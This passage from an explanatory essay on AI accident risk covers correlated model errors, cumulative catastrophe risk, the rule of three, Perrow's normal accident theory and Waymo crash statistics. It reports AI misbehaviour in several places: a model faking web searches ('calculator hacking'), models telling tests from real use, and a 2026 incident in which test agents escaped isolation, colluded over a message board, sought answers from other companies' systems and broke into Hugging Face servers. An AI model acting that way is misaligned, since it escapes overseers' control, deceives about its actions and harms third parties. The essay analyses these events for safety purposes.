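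A year without an error is practically impossible in the first case and 96 per cent likely in the second. A regulator who had only last year's records would probably judge the second system safer. But pharmacists who could easily handle one wrong dose a day might be overwhelmed by 10,000 in a day. Correlation therefore lowers the chance of seeing any error in a given period but makes the worst day much worse.

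A single release can expose many users to a new fault. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes "calculator hacking", a fault that appeared with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. In a later model, GPT-5.4, the rate was about 35 in 100,000. Everyone using the same model was at risk of encountering the fault, although most users would never have done so.

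Researchers call dependence on the same model "algorithmic monoculture". According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it, yet leave society worse off than if they had made separate, less precise judgements, because they all make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the errors of institutions that share a model as perfectly correlated, which is true if they give it the same case and it always gives the same answer. Two hospitals with different patients give the model different cases, so their errors will overlap only where the patients share a feature that the model handles badly.

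Buying models from different companies only partly protects against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern holds, replacing weak models with better ones reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining errors more likely to be shared.

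Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each of 20 firms ranked the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent (0.75 to the twentieth power) would get no interview anywhere. If all the firms used one model with one ranking, 75 per cent would get none. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20 per cent got none. Here the errors fall repeatedly on the same people instead of on the same day. Not every rejection is an error, since 20 perfect judges would also all reject an unsuitable applicant.

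How much of this agreement is excessive depends on the comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any such finding depends on what researchers assume independent models would do, and on which models and questions they include. Many models will get the harder questions wrong. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so even two people answering independently may choose the same one more than a third of the time. Agreement above the 33 per cent baseline is therefore weaker evidence of a common cause. But if 20 firms reject the same good applicant, she is harmed equally whether their models learned the mistake from the same data or made it independently.

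### Whether anything possible happens eventually

A stronger version of the repeated-trials argument holds that a catastrophe, if it is possible at all, must happen eventually. Let h_t be the chance of a first catastrophe in year t, given that none has happened before. The chance of never having one is the product of all the yearly chances of escape:

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

Whether this product shrinks to zero depends on how the yearly risk changes. Each row below assumes a risk of 1 per cent in the first year.

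| Yearly risk after the first year | No catastrophe in 100 years | No catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0% |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 90% | 90% |
| Falls by half each year | 98% | 98% |
| Falls to 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | 95% | 0% |
| Grows by a tenth each year | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, the yearly risks of 1, 0.9, 0.81 per cent and so on add up to 10 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe cannot exceed this sum, even over infinite time. In general, if no single year's risk is 100 per cent, a catastrophe is certain only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. The fourth row just meets this condition, but the chance of a catastrophe would take about 10³⁰ years to reach one half. It can therefore be true that a catastrophe will eventually happen, yet irrelevant to any decision. In the last row, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls to 36 per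 cent after only 25 years.

People have had the same argument about nuclear war. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C.P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", according to The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, later made the case more carefully in *Nuclear War*, where he compares nuclear deterrence to repeated games of Russian roulette. Someone who plays once a day with a 600-chamber revolver has only about a 5 per cent chance of dying in the first month, but extra chambers only delay the death. This is correct for a revolver, because its odds never change. Hellman did not think war was unavoidable, and argued that people should reduce each of the small risks that add up to it.

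The Strategist replies that the yearly risks of war are neither fixed nor independent. The risk was lower in 1963 *because* it had been so high in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The article also cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, that a risk starting at 1 per cent and falling by a fifth each year comes to 5 per cent over all time. If the risk halved each year instead, the total would be only 2 per cent, although some campaigners rightly object that the yearly risk would never reach zero.

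The yearly risk from AI would shrink if developers removed the cause of each near miss, if a limited accident led governments to restrict dangerous uses, or if people stopped using a system. It would grow if companies gave more capable systems more freedom to act, or released them faster than they could test them. Wider use also raises the yearly risk. If use doubles in a year, the risk per use has to fall by 55 per cent for the yearly risk to fall by 10 per cent.

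Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, expects the risk from superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to stay high. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he compared controlling it to building a "perpetual safety machine" that must never make a mistake, no matter how advanced it becomes or who attacks it. In an earlier interview, Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, he accepted a 99.99 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century, which is equivalent to a constant risk of almost 9 per cent a year.

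Repeated trials alone cannot justify such a figure. A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible, but the table shows that a system can run forever with a good chance of never failing if its risk falls fast enough. Yampolskiy's case therefore depends on his further claims that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that one slip would be enough. He reports that some colleagues expect AI to help make AI safe, which would be one way for the risk to fall, but he does not believe it will work. He does not call extinction unavoidable, and he wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence and hopes that developers' self-interest will stop them from building it.

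### How many clean tests show that an error is rare

If developers test an AI system before release and find no dangerous errors, the result only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A higher error rate would make an error-free test even less likely, so after n trials without an error, developers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n.

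Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, citing a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Aronson explains in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* that if a side effect does not appear in a trial with 100 patients, it may still affect up to 3 per cent of those who later take the drug. With 1,000 patients, the limit is 0.3 per cent.

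A developer needs about three million error-free trials to show that an AI system errs less than once in a million uses. If one error occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total. In July 2025, ChatGPT users were sending three million prompts in less than two minutes, so they could almost immediately encounter a fault that a very large test had missed.

The rule of three can also make a good record look alarming. Hellman likens 66 years without nuclear war to 66 tosses of a coin that all came up tails. Under the rule, that record puts an upper limit of about 4.5 per cent on the yearly risk. A constant risk that high would make war 99 per cent likely within a century, but the record is also compatible with a risk close to zero.

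The upper limit is not a best estimate of the error rate, and an estimate should take into account what the analyst knew before testing. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend a Bayesian method, which combines the test results with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible rate seemed before the test. They warn that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting estimates. After 100,000 trials without an error, for example, one common prior of this kind gives an average estimate of one error in 100,000 uses, and another gives half that. Good evidence about earlier versions of a model can justify a lower estimate, as long as the new version has not changed in any important way.

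Trials must also resemble real use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to predict how often that model would misbehave after release. Across three releases, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted, mostly because the test environment differed from the real one. Models can also recognise conventional tests and may behave differently in them. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it correctly identified at least 98.9 per cent of the conventional tests and mistook only about 5 per cent of real conversations for tests.

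Even a realistic simulation can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent, the figure the rule of three gives for 100,000 trials without a failure. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once would be about 10 per cent.

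Jones and colleagues can use fewer prompts because they measure how likely the model is to give a dangerous answer to each one, even if it does not give one. They then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small sample to the still riskier ones that a larger sample would contain. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method works only if the rarest prompts follow the same pattern as the ones in the sample.

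None of these methods solves the problem of a shared fault that appears only in circumstances the test didn't include. If the dosing software fails on only one day in 10,000, three million error-free trials run on a single ordinary day still sample only one day.

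## Why complex systems are said to produce accidents however well they are run

Another argument for expecting harm is that small failures can combine to cause an accident, even if each would do little damage alone. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed this argument after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). According to his normal accident theory, some systems are structured so that they will eventually have a serious accident, even if everyone who designs and runs them does a good job.

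### Four small failures at Three Mile Island

Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people design, build or run is perfect. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001), he lists the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment as things that can fail. Engineers know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms, which deal with most single failures. But occasionally two or more failures interact in a way that no designer foresaw and no training covered, and defeat the safeguards.

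Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. Backup pumps started automatically, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed, so no water got through. As pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened as designed, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because the light responded to the signal telling the valve to close, not to its actual position.

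Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. He argues that the operators could easily have handled any one of them. But a gauge reading suggested there was too much water in the system, when water was escaping and turning to steam. The operators cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do, and made the accident worse. More than half of the core melted. According to Perrow, all of it could have melted if somebody who arrived about two hours into the accident had not recognised the problem.

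Perrow traces the accident to two properties of the plant. The first, which he calls interactive complexity, is that its parts could affect one another in ways the operators had not foreseen and could not readily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that a failure in one part spread to the next before anyone could step in. A reactor core goes on producing heat after shutdown, so the operators could not stop everything while they worked out what was wrong. The table gives some of Perrow's examples.

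| | Simple ("linear") interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines | Universities |

Perrow expects "system accidents", his term for accidents that come from unforeseen interactions, mainly where complex interactions and tight coupling occur together. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a breach, but the failure is easy to understand. A university has many unexpected interactions, but it usually has time to deal with them. If a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the department can postpone it.

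Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because the possibility of them is built into the system, though he thinks they are rare. Accidents in which a part or a person simply fails are far more common, and he considers those preventable. His theory therefore does not cover some of the best-known disasters of the 1980s, including the gas leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the explosion at Chernobyl. In each case, he writes, people made large mistakes and could have avoided the accident.

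Even an unavoidable accident need not become a catastrophe. The Bhopal leak killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Perrow cites a US government calculation that 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years could have been as deadly, but conditions such as wind direction and the number of people nearby were never as bad. He recommends abandoning systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, scaling them back sharply, or redesigning them to be simpler and more loosely coupled. Recommending redesign makes sense only if the rate of accidents can be changed.

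### When safeguards add complexity

Perrow also argues that precautions can create new kinds of accident, because every backup or alarm is another part that can fail or interfere with the rest. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more recent case, in which a faulty update to a popular security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

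People may also take less care when they know a safeguard exists. A pharmacist who believes software has already checked every dose may check less thoroughly. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that redundancy, the use of duplicate parts or people, may do more harm than good.

Perrow also doubts that an organisation can be centralised and decentralised at the same time, as such systems require. When failures interact in unexpected ways, the people on the spot need the freedom to improvise, but when failures spread quickly, someone at the centre has to impose a fast response that everybody follows.

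Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), disputes that more control must mean more danger. As Kroll and colleagues explain her position, a new safeguard can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and check it against that model. Problems arise when people add safeguards afterwards and then fail to update them as the system changes. The best solution is a redesign that removes the hazard, because it reduces both risk and complexity. For example, a hospital that stops keeping a concentrated drug on its wards does not need an alarm to stop a nurse from injecting it undiluted. Perrow proposes something similar for nuclear plants, where he sees no engineering reason to store spent fuel on top of the plant.

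### Which AI systems fit the theory

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2018) argues that many AI systems meet both of Perrow's conditions. They are complex because nobody can fully trace how a neural network arrives at its output or anticipate every situation it will meet. They also contain ordinary programming mistakes, 15 to 50 per 1,000 lines of code by industry estimates. They are tightly coupled where they act faster than people can intervene, as in share trading, cyberattacks and combat.

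A human supervisor may not help much in such cases. Maas cites the Patriot air defence batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, after operators had come to trust the system. He also expects few warnings, because an opaque system may come close to an accident without anyone noticing. He concludes that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

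Maas makes two exceptions to the theory. When a court uses software to help decide a sentence, the decision passes through a slow human organisation, which leaves time to spot mistakes. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety and a reason to share lessons. The theory fits best where rivals compete on speed, above all in war.

He moves rather quickly from a model being opaque to a system being complex. Perhaps nobody can explain why the hospital's dosing software suggested 50 milligrams, but the failure is simple, and a pharmacist can catch it by looking at the patient's chart. But if the hospital also lets the software set the alarm limits on the pump that delivers the drug, one wrong assumption about the patient's weight could both cause the overdose and prevent the alarm from sounding. This is much closer to what happened at Three Mile Island, and the hospital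 could avoid it by setting the alarm limits separately.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) disagreed with Maas about coupling. They considered the AI of the time complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems passed one model's output straight to another. They expected this to change, and thought it was "only a matter of time" before a normal accident occurred. Developers now run groups of agents that hand work to one another, so the 2023 assessment of coupling is out of date for some systems.

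Their examples do not fit the theory well, however. In one, a translation system turned "good morning" into "attack them", which got an innocent man into trouble with the police. The mistake was serious, but the chain of events was short and easy to follow, and a person who knew the language could have caught the error. Bianchi and colleagues also write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, although Perrow does not count it as a system accident.

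They add two properties to Perrow's list. AI is widely available, so it can fail in many places, as in the argument from repeated trials. It is also incomplete, meaning it works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail in unfamiliar conditions. They suggest reducing coupling where possible. For example, if a language model can control a car's brakes and steering, the car could ask the user to confirm each operation. This would work for choosing a new route but would be far too slow in an emergency.

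In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) turn the theory into a checklist. They grade a system's coupling and complexity and combine the grades into a rating of the risk of a system accident, from low to catastrophic. They also ask how soon the AI's output takes effect, how easily operators can see what is happening, how closely they are watching and whether they can correct a failure. A shopkeeper who reviews an AI's orders once a week can undo most mistakes before the goods arrive, but a trader supervising an AI may have only seconds to correct one.

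One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. They rate the risk of a system accident as medium for the robot's movements and low for the cleanliness of the floor, and put the worst damage at a few hundred dollars. A footnote adds that a similar robot later became tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. This was more harm than they had thought possible. Analysts can grade only the interactions they think of, and the checklist doesn't include the probability that they have missed one.

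### Organisations that rarely have accidents

Around the time Perrow's book appeared, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers in Berkeley began to study organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents. They looked at US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company. *Organizing for Reliability*, a book about this research, describes the best cases as "nearly error free". On a carrier, planes land on a crowded, moving deck full of fuel and weapons, and even a junior crew member can stop a landing by reporting an obstruction.

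The psychologist Karl Weick identified several habits that such high reliability organisations share. In Williams and Yampolskiy's summary, these organisations give safety priority, design carefully, keep backups, train constantly and expect everyone to watch for trouble. They address Perrow's dilemma by letting people on the spot make decisions, and they rely on shared training and goals to keep those decisions consistent.

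Researchers chose these organisations for their good records, which makes it hard to tell what caused those records. To show that the habits matter, they would also have to look for organisations with the same habits that still had accidents. A company competing on price may also be unable to match what the navy spends on training and spare crew.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and Marais, 2011) raises a different objection, that the findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Leveson's wider work distinguishes safety from reliability, because a system can injure someone even when every part does exactly what its specification requires. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a control system on its 737 MAX had already worked well in a military tanker. Kroll and colleagues point out that the MAX had important differences, which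 Boeing did not explain to pilots, and that fatal crashes followed.

Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls in an arsenal that had looked like a success for high reliability theory, because no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm system was meant to protect the bases, but because of a wiring fault, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin sent pilots running to nuclear-armed interceptors, and an officer had to stop them from taking off.

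Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the cases better. Perrow adds that Sagan strengthened the theory by showing how group interests prevented military organisations from learning from accidents. But someone did stop the planes in Wisconsin, and a supporter of high reliability theory could cite that as evidence that the organisation caught the error in time.

### Whether any evidence could refute the theory

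Critics argue that normal accident theory cannot be falsified, because no evidence could count against it. If a complex, tightly coupled system has an accident, the theory's supporters can say they expected it. If the system runs for 50 years without one, they can say such accidents are rare. If investigators find that somebody was careless, supporters can say it was not the kind of accident the theory describes.

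Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and people feared that this year 2000 problem, or Y2K, would cause failures around the world at midnight on 31 December 1999. In a new edition of his book, Perrow treated it as the "quintessential" normal accident of the time. Many computers did fail, but the failures stayed local. He credited the repairs made beforehand and concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. That conclusion is reasonable, but it changes only the estimate of how tightly coupled the world is and leaves the theory intact.

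Part of the theory can be tested. If researchers grade systems for complexity and coupling before any accident, those with high grades should later have more system accidents than otherwise similar systems. Perrow cites work by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker on the petroleum industry in support of this prediction. The claim that an accident will happen "eventually" is much harder to test. Shrivastava and colleagues, whom Williams and Yampolskiy quote, call such inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes", because the accident may not happen within the system's lifetime.

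Shrivastava and colleagues think the two theories describe different periods in an organisation's life. At first, well-trained staff follow good procedures and manage dangerous work safely. Over the years, a clean safety record makes them complacent, and they take shortcuts that save time and seem harmless. When an emergency then requires everyone to follow the procedures together, they no longer can. On this account, a good record can help cause the next accident, but managers can slow this decline by checking how people actually work.

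### Accident rates in flying and nuclear power

Perrow lists aircraft and the air transport system among the complex and tightly coupled systems to which his theory applies, yet flying has become far safer. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT, puts a passenger's risk of death per boarding of a commercial flight at one in 350,000 in 1968–1977, one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell about 39-fold in half a century. Passenger numbers grew much less than that, so total deaths also fell.

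In his 2001 entry, Perrow acknowledged that flying was already very safe, but wrote that growing air traffic "guarantees catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis". This has not happened. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents among 40.6 million flights in 2024, and only some of them killed many people.

He attributes the improvement to jet engines, which are simpler than the piston engines they replaced, and to better rules for keeping aircraft apart, which loosened the coupling between flights. If he is right, engineers and regulators can change the properties that are supposed to make accidents inevitable. His explanation also makes the theory harder to refute, because supporters can move a system into a safer category once its record improves.

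The record of nuclear power is harder to interpret because there are so few accidents. Cores melted or exploded at Three Mile Island in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011, where a tsunami knocked out the backup power. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year), so there had been one such accident in roughly 4,800 reactor-years. At that rate, with some 400 reactors in service, the world would have one about every 12 years.

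There have been none since, over about 6,000 further reactor-years. This is encouraging, but it is consistent both with reactors being much safer and with their being no safer than before. At the old rate, the expected number of accidents in that time would have been 1.2, and the chance of seeing none about 29 per cent. Perrow expected in 2001 that nuclear accidents would increase. They have not so far, but it is too early to rule this out.

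Several conditions helped make flying safe. Regulators certify each type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and the type then stays in service for decades with few changes. Independent investigators examine crashes and publish what they find. Pilots can report their own mistakes under schemes that protect them from punishment, which reveals problems before anyone dies. Pilots share the danger with their passengers. The rest of the industry survives even the worst crash and can learn from it.

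AI has few of these advantages. Developers replace models within months, so experience with one may be of little use with the next. No regulator tests most AI systems before release. Accidents may leave no wreckage to examine, and AI systems rarely injure the people who build them. Some users also deliberately look for weaknesses that make AI systems fail. But developers can record almost everything a model does and change every copy at once, which no aircraft manufacturer can do. They can also pause most systems without the danger of switching off an engine in flight.

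### Known hazards and the breach of Hugging Face

A disaster can look like bad luck even when somebody foresaw it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues argue that people knew of the hazards behind catastrophes such as Chernobyl and Challenger but did not act on them. Engineers repeatedly warned that cold weather endangered Challenger, for example, but managers went ahead with the launch. The paper's main point about AI is that good scores on tests such as AUC, a measure of how accurately a model classifies cases, describe the model, while safety also depends on the organisations that build and use it. The hazards it lists include constant haste, a dislike of bad news and a habit of blaming operators.

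This view is more hopeful than Perrow's, because organisations can change how they respond to warnings. But hindsight may exaggerate how much the warnings revealed. Investigators search the records of failed projects, and they might find similar warnings if they also searched the records of projects that went well. Perrow similarly complains that after an accident, people blame certain conditions at the plant without checking how many other plants had the same conditions and no accident.

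In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have been working separately began to leave one another messages, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. No person directed them to do this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

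Parts of this account fit Perrow's theory closely. OpenAI had meant to isolate the tests, but they affected one another through a shared internal service. Some agents set aside their own tasks to help the group, and others dropped their objections when another agent told them to go ahead. The staff who repaired the service in early July did not understand the agents' messages, and the agents had rebuilt their message board by 8 July, the day the repair was finished. The attack moved quickly once it began. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) cites Hugging Face's report of "tens of thousands of automated actions".

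Tight coupling fits less well. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, two months before the breach. A test can also be put on hold, unlike a reactor core, and OpenAI had interrupted its hacking tests in early July before restarting them. The table lists the main contributing conditions, how much people knew about them beforehand and what OpenAI has done or promised since.

| Condition | Known before the breach? | OpenAI's response |
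|---|---|---|
| The tests ran with weaker safeguards than public products | Yes, OpenAI had chosen this to measure what the models could do | Requires monitoring of the models' written reasoning in such tests |
| Many tasks may have been impossible | Partly: no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 | Rewards models for stopping or reporting a broken task |
| Agents could communicate and reach the internet | Yes, one team saw both in late May | Is isolating tests more strictly |
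| Warnings did not stop the tests | Yes, an alert on 27 June led to no halt | Sets clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a test |
| Software contained undiscovered flaws | Not these particular flaws | Tests its defences continuously against simulated attacks |

Most of these conditions could have been changed before the breach. The impossible tasks mattered a great deal, because 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 unsolved ones. The weaker safeguards also made a large difference. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI already had these controls, so it could have made the hazard smaller than it was in July.

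OpenAI also writes that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is weaker evidence, because investigators improved the monitoring using what they had learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. Axios reports that when a security tool raised the alarm on 27 June, the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

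The change to the response rules deals with this more directly than another alarm would. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, the test continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. The new rule resembles the practice on an aircraft carrier and matches Kroll and colleagues' recommendation that an organisation decide in advance to treat a safety concern as decisive. False alarms will cause delays, and managers may be tempted to relax the rule after a few quiet months.

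High reliability theory explains more of this incident than normal accident theory does, because small irregularities appeared weeks before the breach and some people noticed them, but the organisation did not connect them. Perrow holds that in a typical system accident nobody does anything seriously wrong. By that standard the breach was mostly a preventable accident, and OpenAI writes that it "should never have occurred".

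But according to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. If the three companies relied on similar test methods, better methods could prevent many such incidents. Some breaches will probably still occur, even at a company that heeds every warning, if capable agents keep finding connections that their developers have not imagined. The damage will then depend on how much the agents can reach before someone stops them.

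## Measured error rates and recorded harms in AI

Driverless cars offer one of the best tests of whether engineers can reduce the rate at which AI systems err or do harm. Crashes are easy to recognise, the cars use the same streets as human drivers, and the largest operator in the United States publishes how far its cars travel.

### Crashes per million miles

That operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives its crash rates over those miles.

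| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row rests on very few events. The published figures imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo's researchers took the human crash rates from police records for the same areas, leaving out motorways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and raised the count of human injury crashes to allow for the third that people never report. These adjustments are reasonable, but Waymo made them and benefits from a high estimate of the human crash rate.

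Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. They read the crash reports that companies had filed with the federal regulator from July 2021 to December 2024, and counted a crash if at least two of the three judged that a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 60 to 75 per cent.

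For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. Both rates are less than half of those in Waymo's own comparison, partly because Teoh and colleagues left out many minor injuries and did not add unreported human crashes. The reduction, 81 per cent, is almost the same as in Waymo's comparison. Because the two methods gave very different rates but nearly the same reduction, the reduction is unlikely to be a product of either method.

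The agreement is weaker for individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while the IIHS figures work out at 76 per cent fewer, or 35 per cent fewer when they include crashes without injuries. One likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted the human rate towards the busy streets its cars use. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven few miles there.

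Neither comparison settles whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but human drivers would be expected to be in only about 1.1 over the same distance, with a one in three chance of none. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

Some of the reduction in injuries also comes from cars having no one inside, rather than from driving skill. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether a car is occupied, fell just as much.

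### Better than which driver?

The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate below that average does not make a driverless car "safe". Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard", though better than nothing.

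Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter benchmarks. Waymo has compared its software with an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for decades, prefers a "careful and competent" driver who adjusts to the situation. A Waymo car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica could meet the first benchmark by braking quickly enough, yet fail Koopman's if it should already have been going more slowly, given the double-parked cars and the children being dropped off.

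These benchmarks work better for single crashes than for rates. To calculate how often attentive drivers crash, researchers would need to know how many miles people drive attentively, and nobody records that. But Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared its cars with a somewhat better group of drivers, those in recent car models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than this group and 92 per cent fewer than drivers in general, so newer human-driven cars would close little of the gap.

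The headline of Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (January 2026) gave the answer "We Don't Know". The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagrees, although Timothy Lee, a journalist it quotes in support, agreed that outsiders should do more of the analysis. The IIHS study has since addressed much of that concern, though it still relies on Waymo's mileage figures. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's current cars have fewer injury crashes on city streets than the average driver. That evidence doesn't cover other companies, snow or motorways.

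There is less evidence that self-driving cars are becoming safer over time than that they are safer than people. IIHS researchers found in 2017 that Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had a crash rate 64 per cent below that of human drivers. The 2026 study found a similar difference of 68 per cent, which Teoh and colleagues take as a sign that Waymo has maintained its level of safety while expanding. Waymo's injury-crash rate fell slightly, from 0.71 per million miles in its figures up to March 2026 to 0.67 in those it reported three months later. But the human rate it uses for comparison also fell, from 3.91 to 3.77, so much of the change may come from where the cars were driving.

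Waymo cars seem to have kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent this. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the US road safety regulator had received many reports of Waymo cars passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025. In November 2026 the regulator opened a review of 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

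Most of the incidents could have come after the update even if the rate per mile had dropped, because Waymo's cars were driving much more. They covered about 51 million miles between April and June 2026 alone, as much as in the whole period that Teoh and colleagues studied. The timing of the incidents therefore doesn't show that the update made things worse, or even that it had no effect. But the update evidently did not stop the cars from passing buses. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so crash statistics would not reveal this error. It caused no physical harm, though it could easily have killed a child.

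### Hallucinations from one model to the next

Developers publish some error rates in system cards, which describe a new model and the tests they ran on it. Aigazine reports OpenAI's results for three versions of GPT-5 on thousands of prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. A separate AI model with web access checked the answers.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
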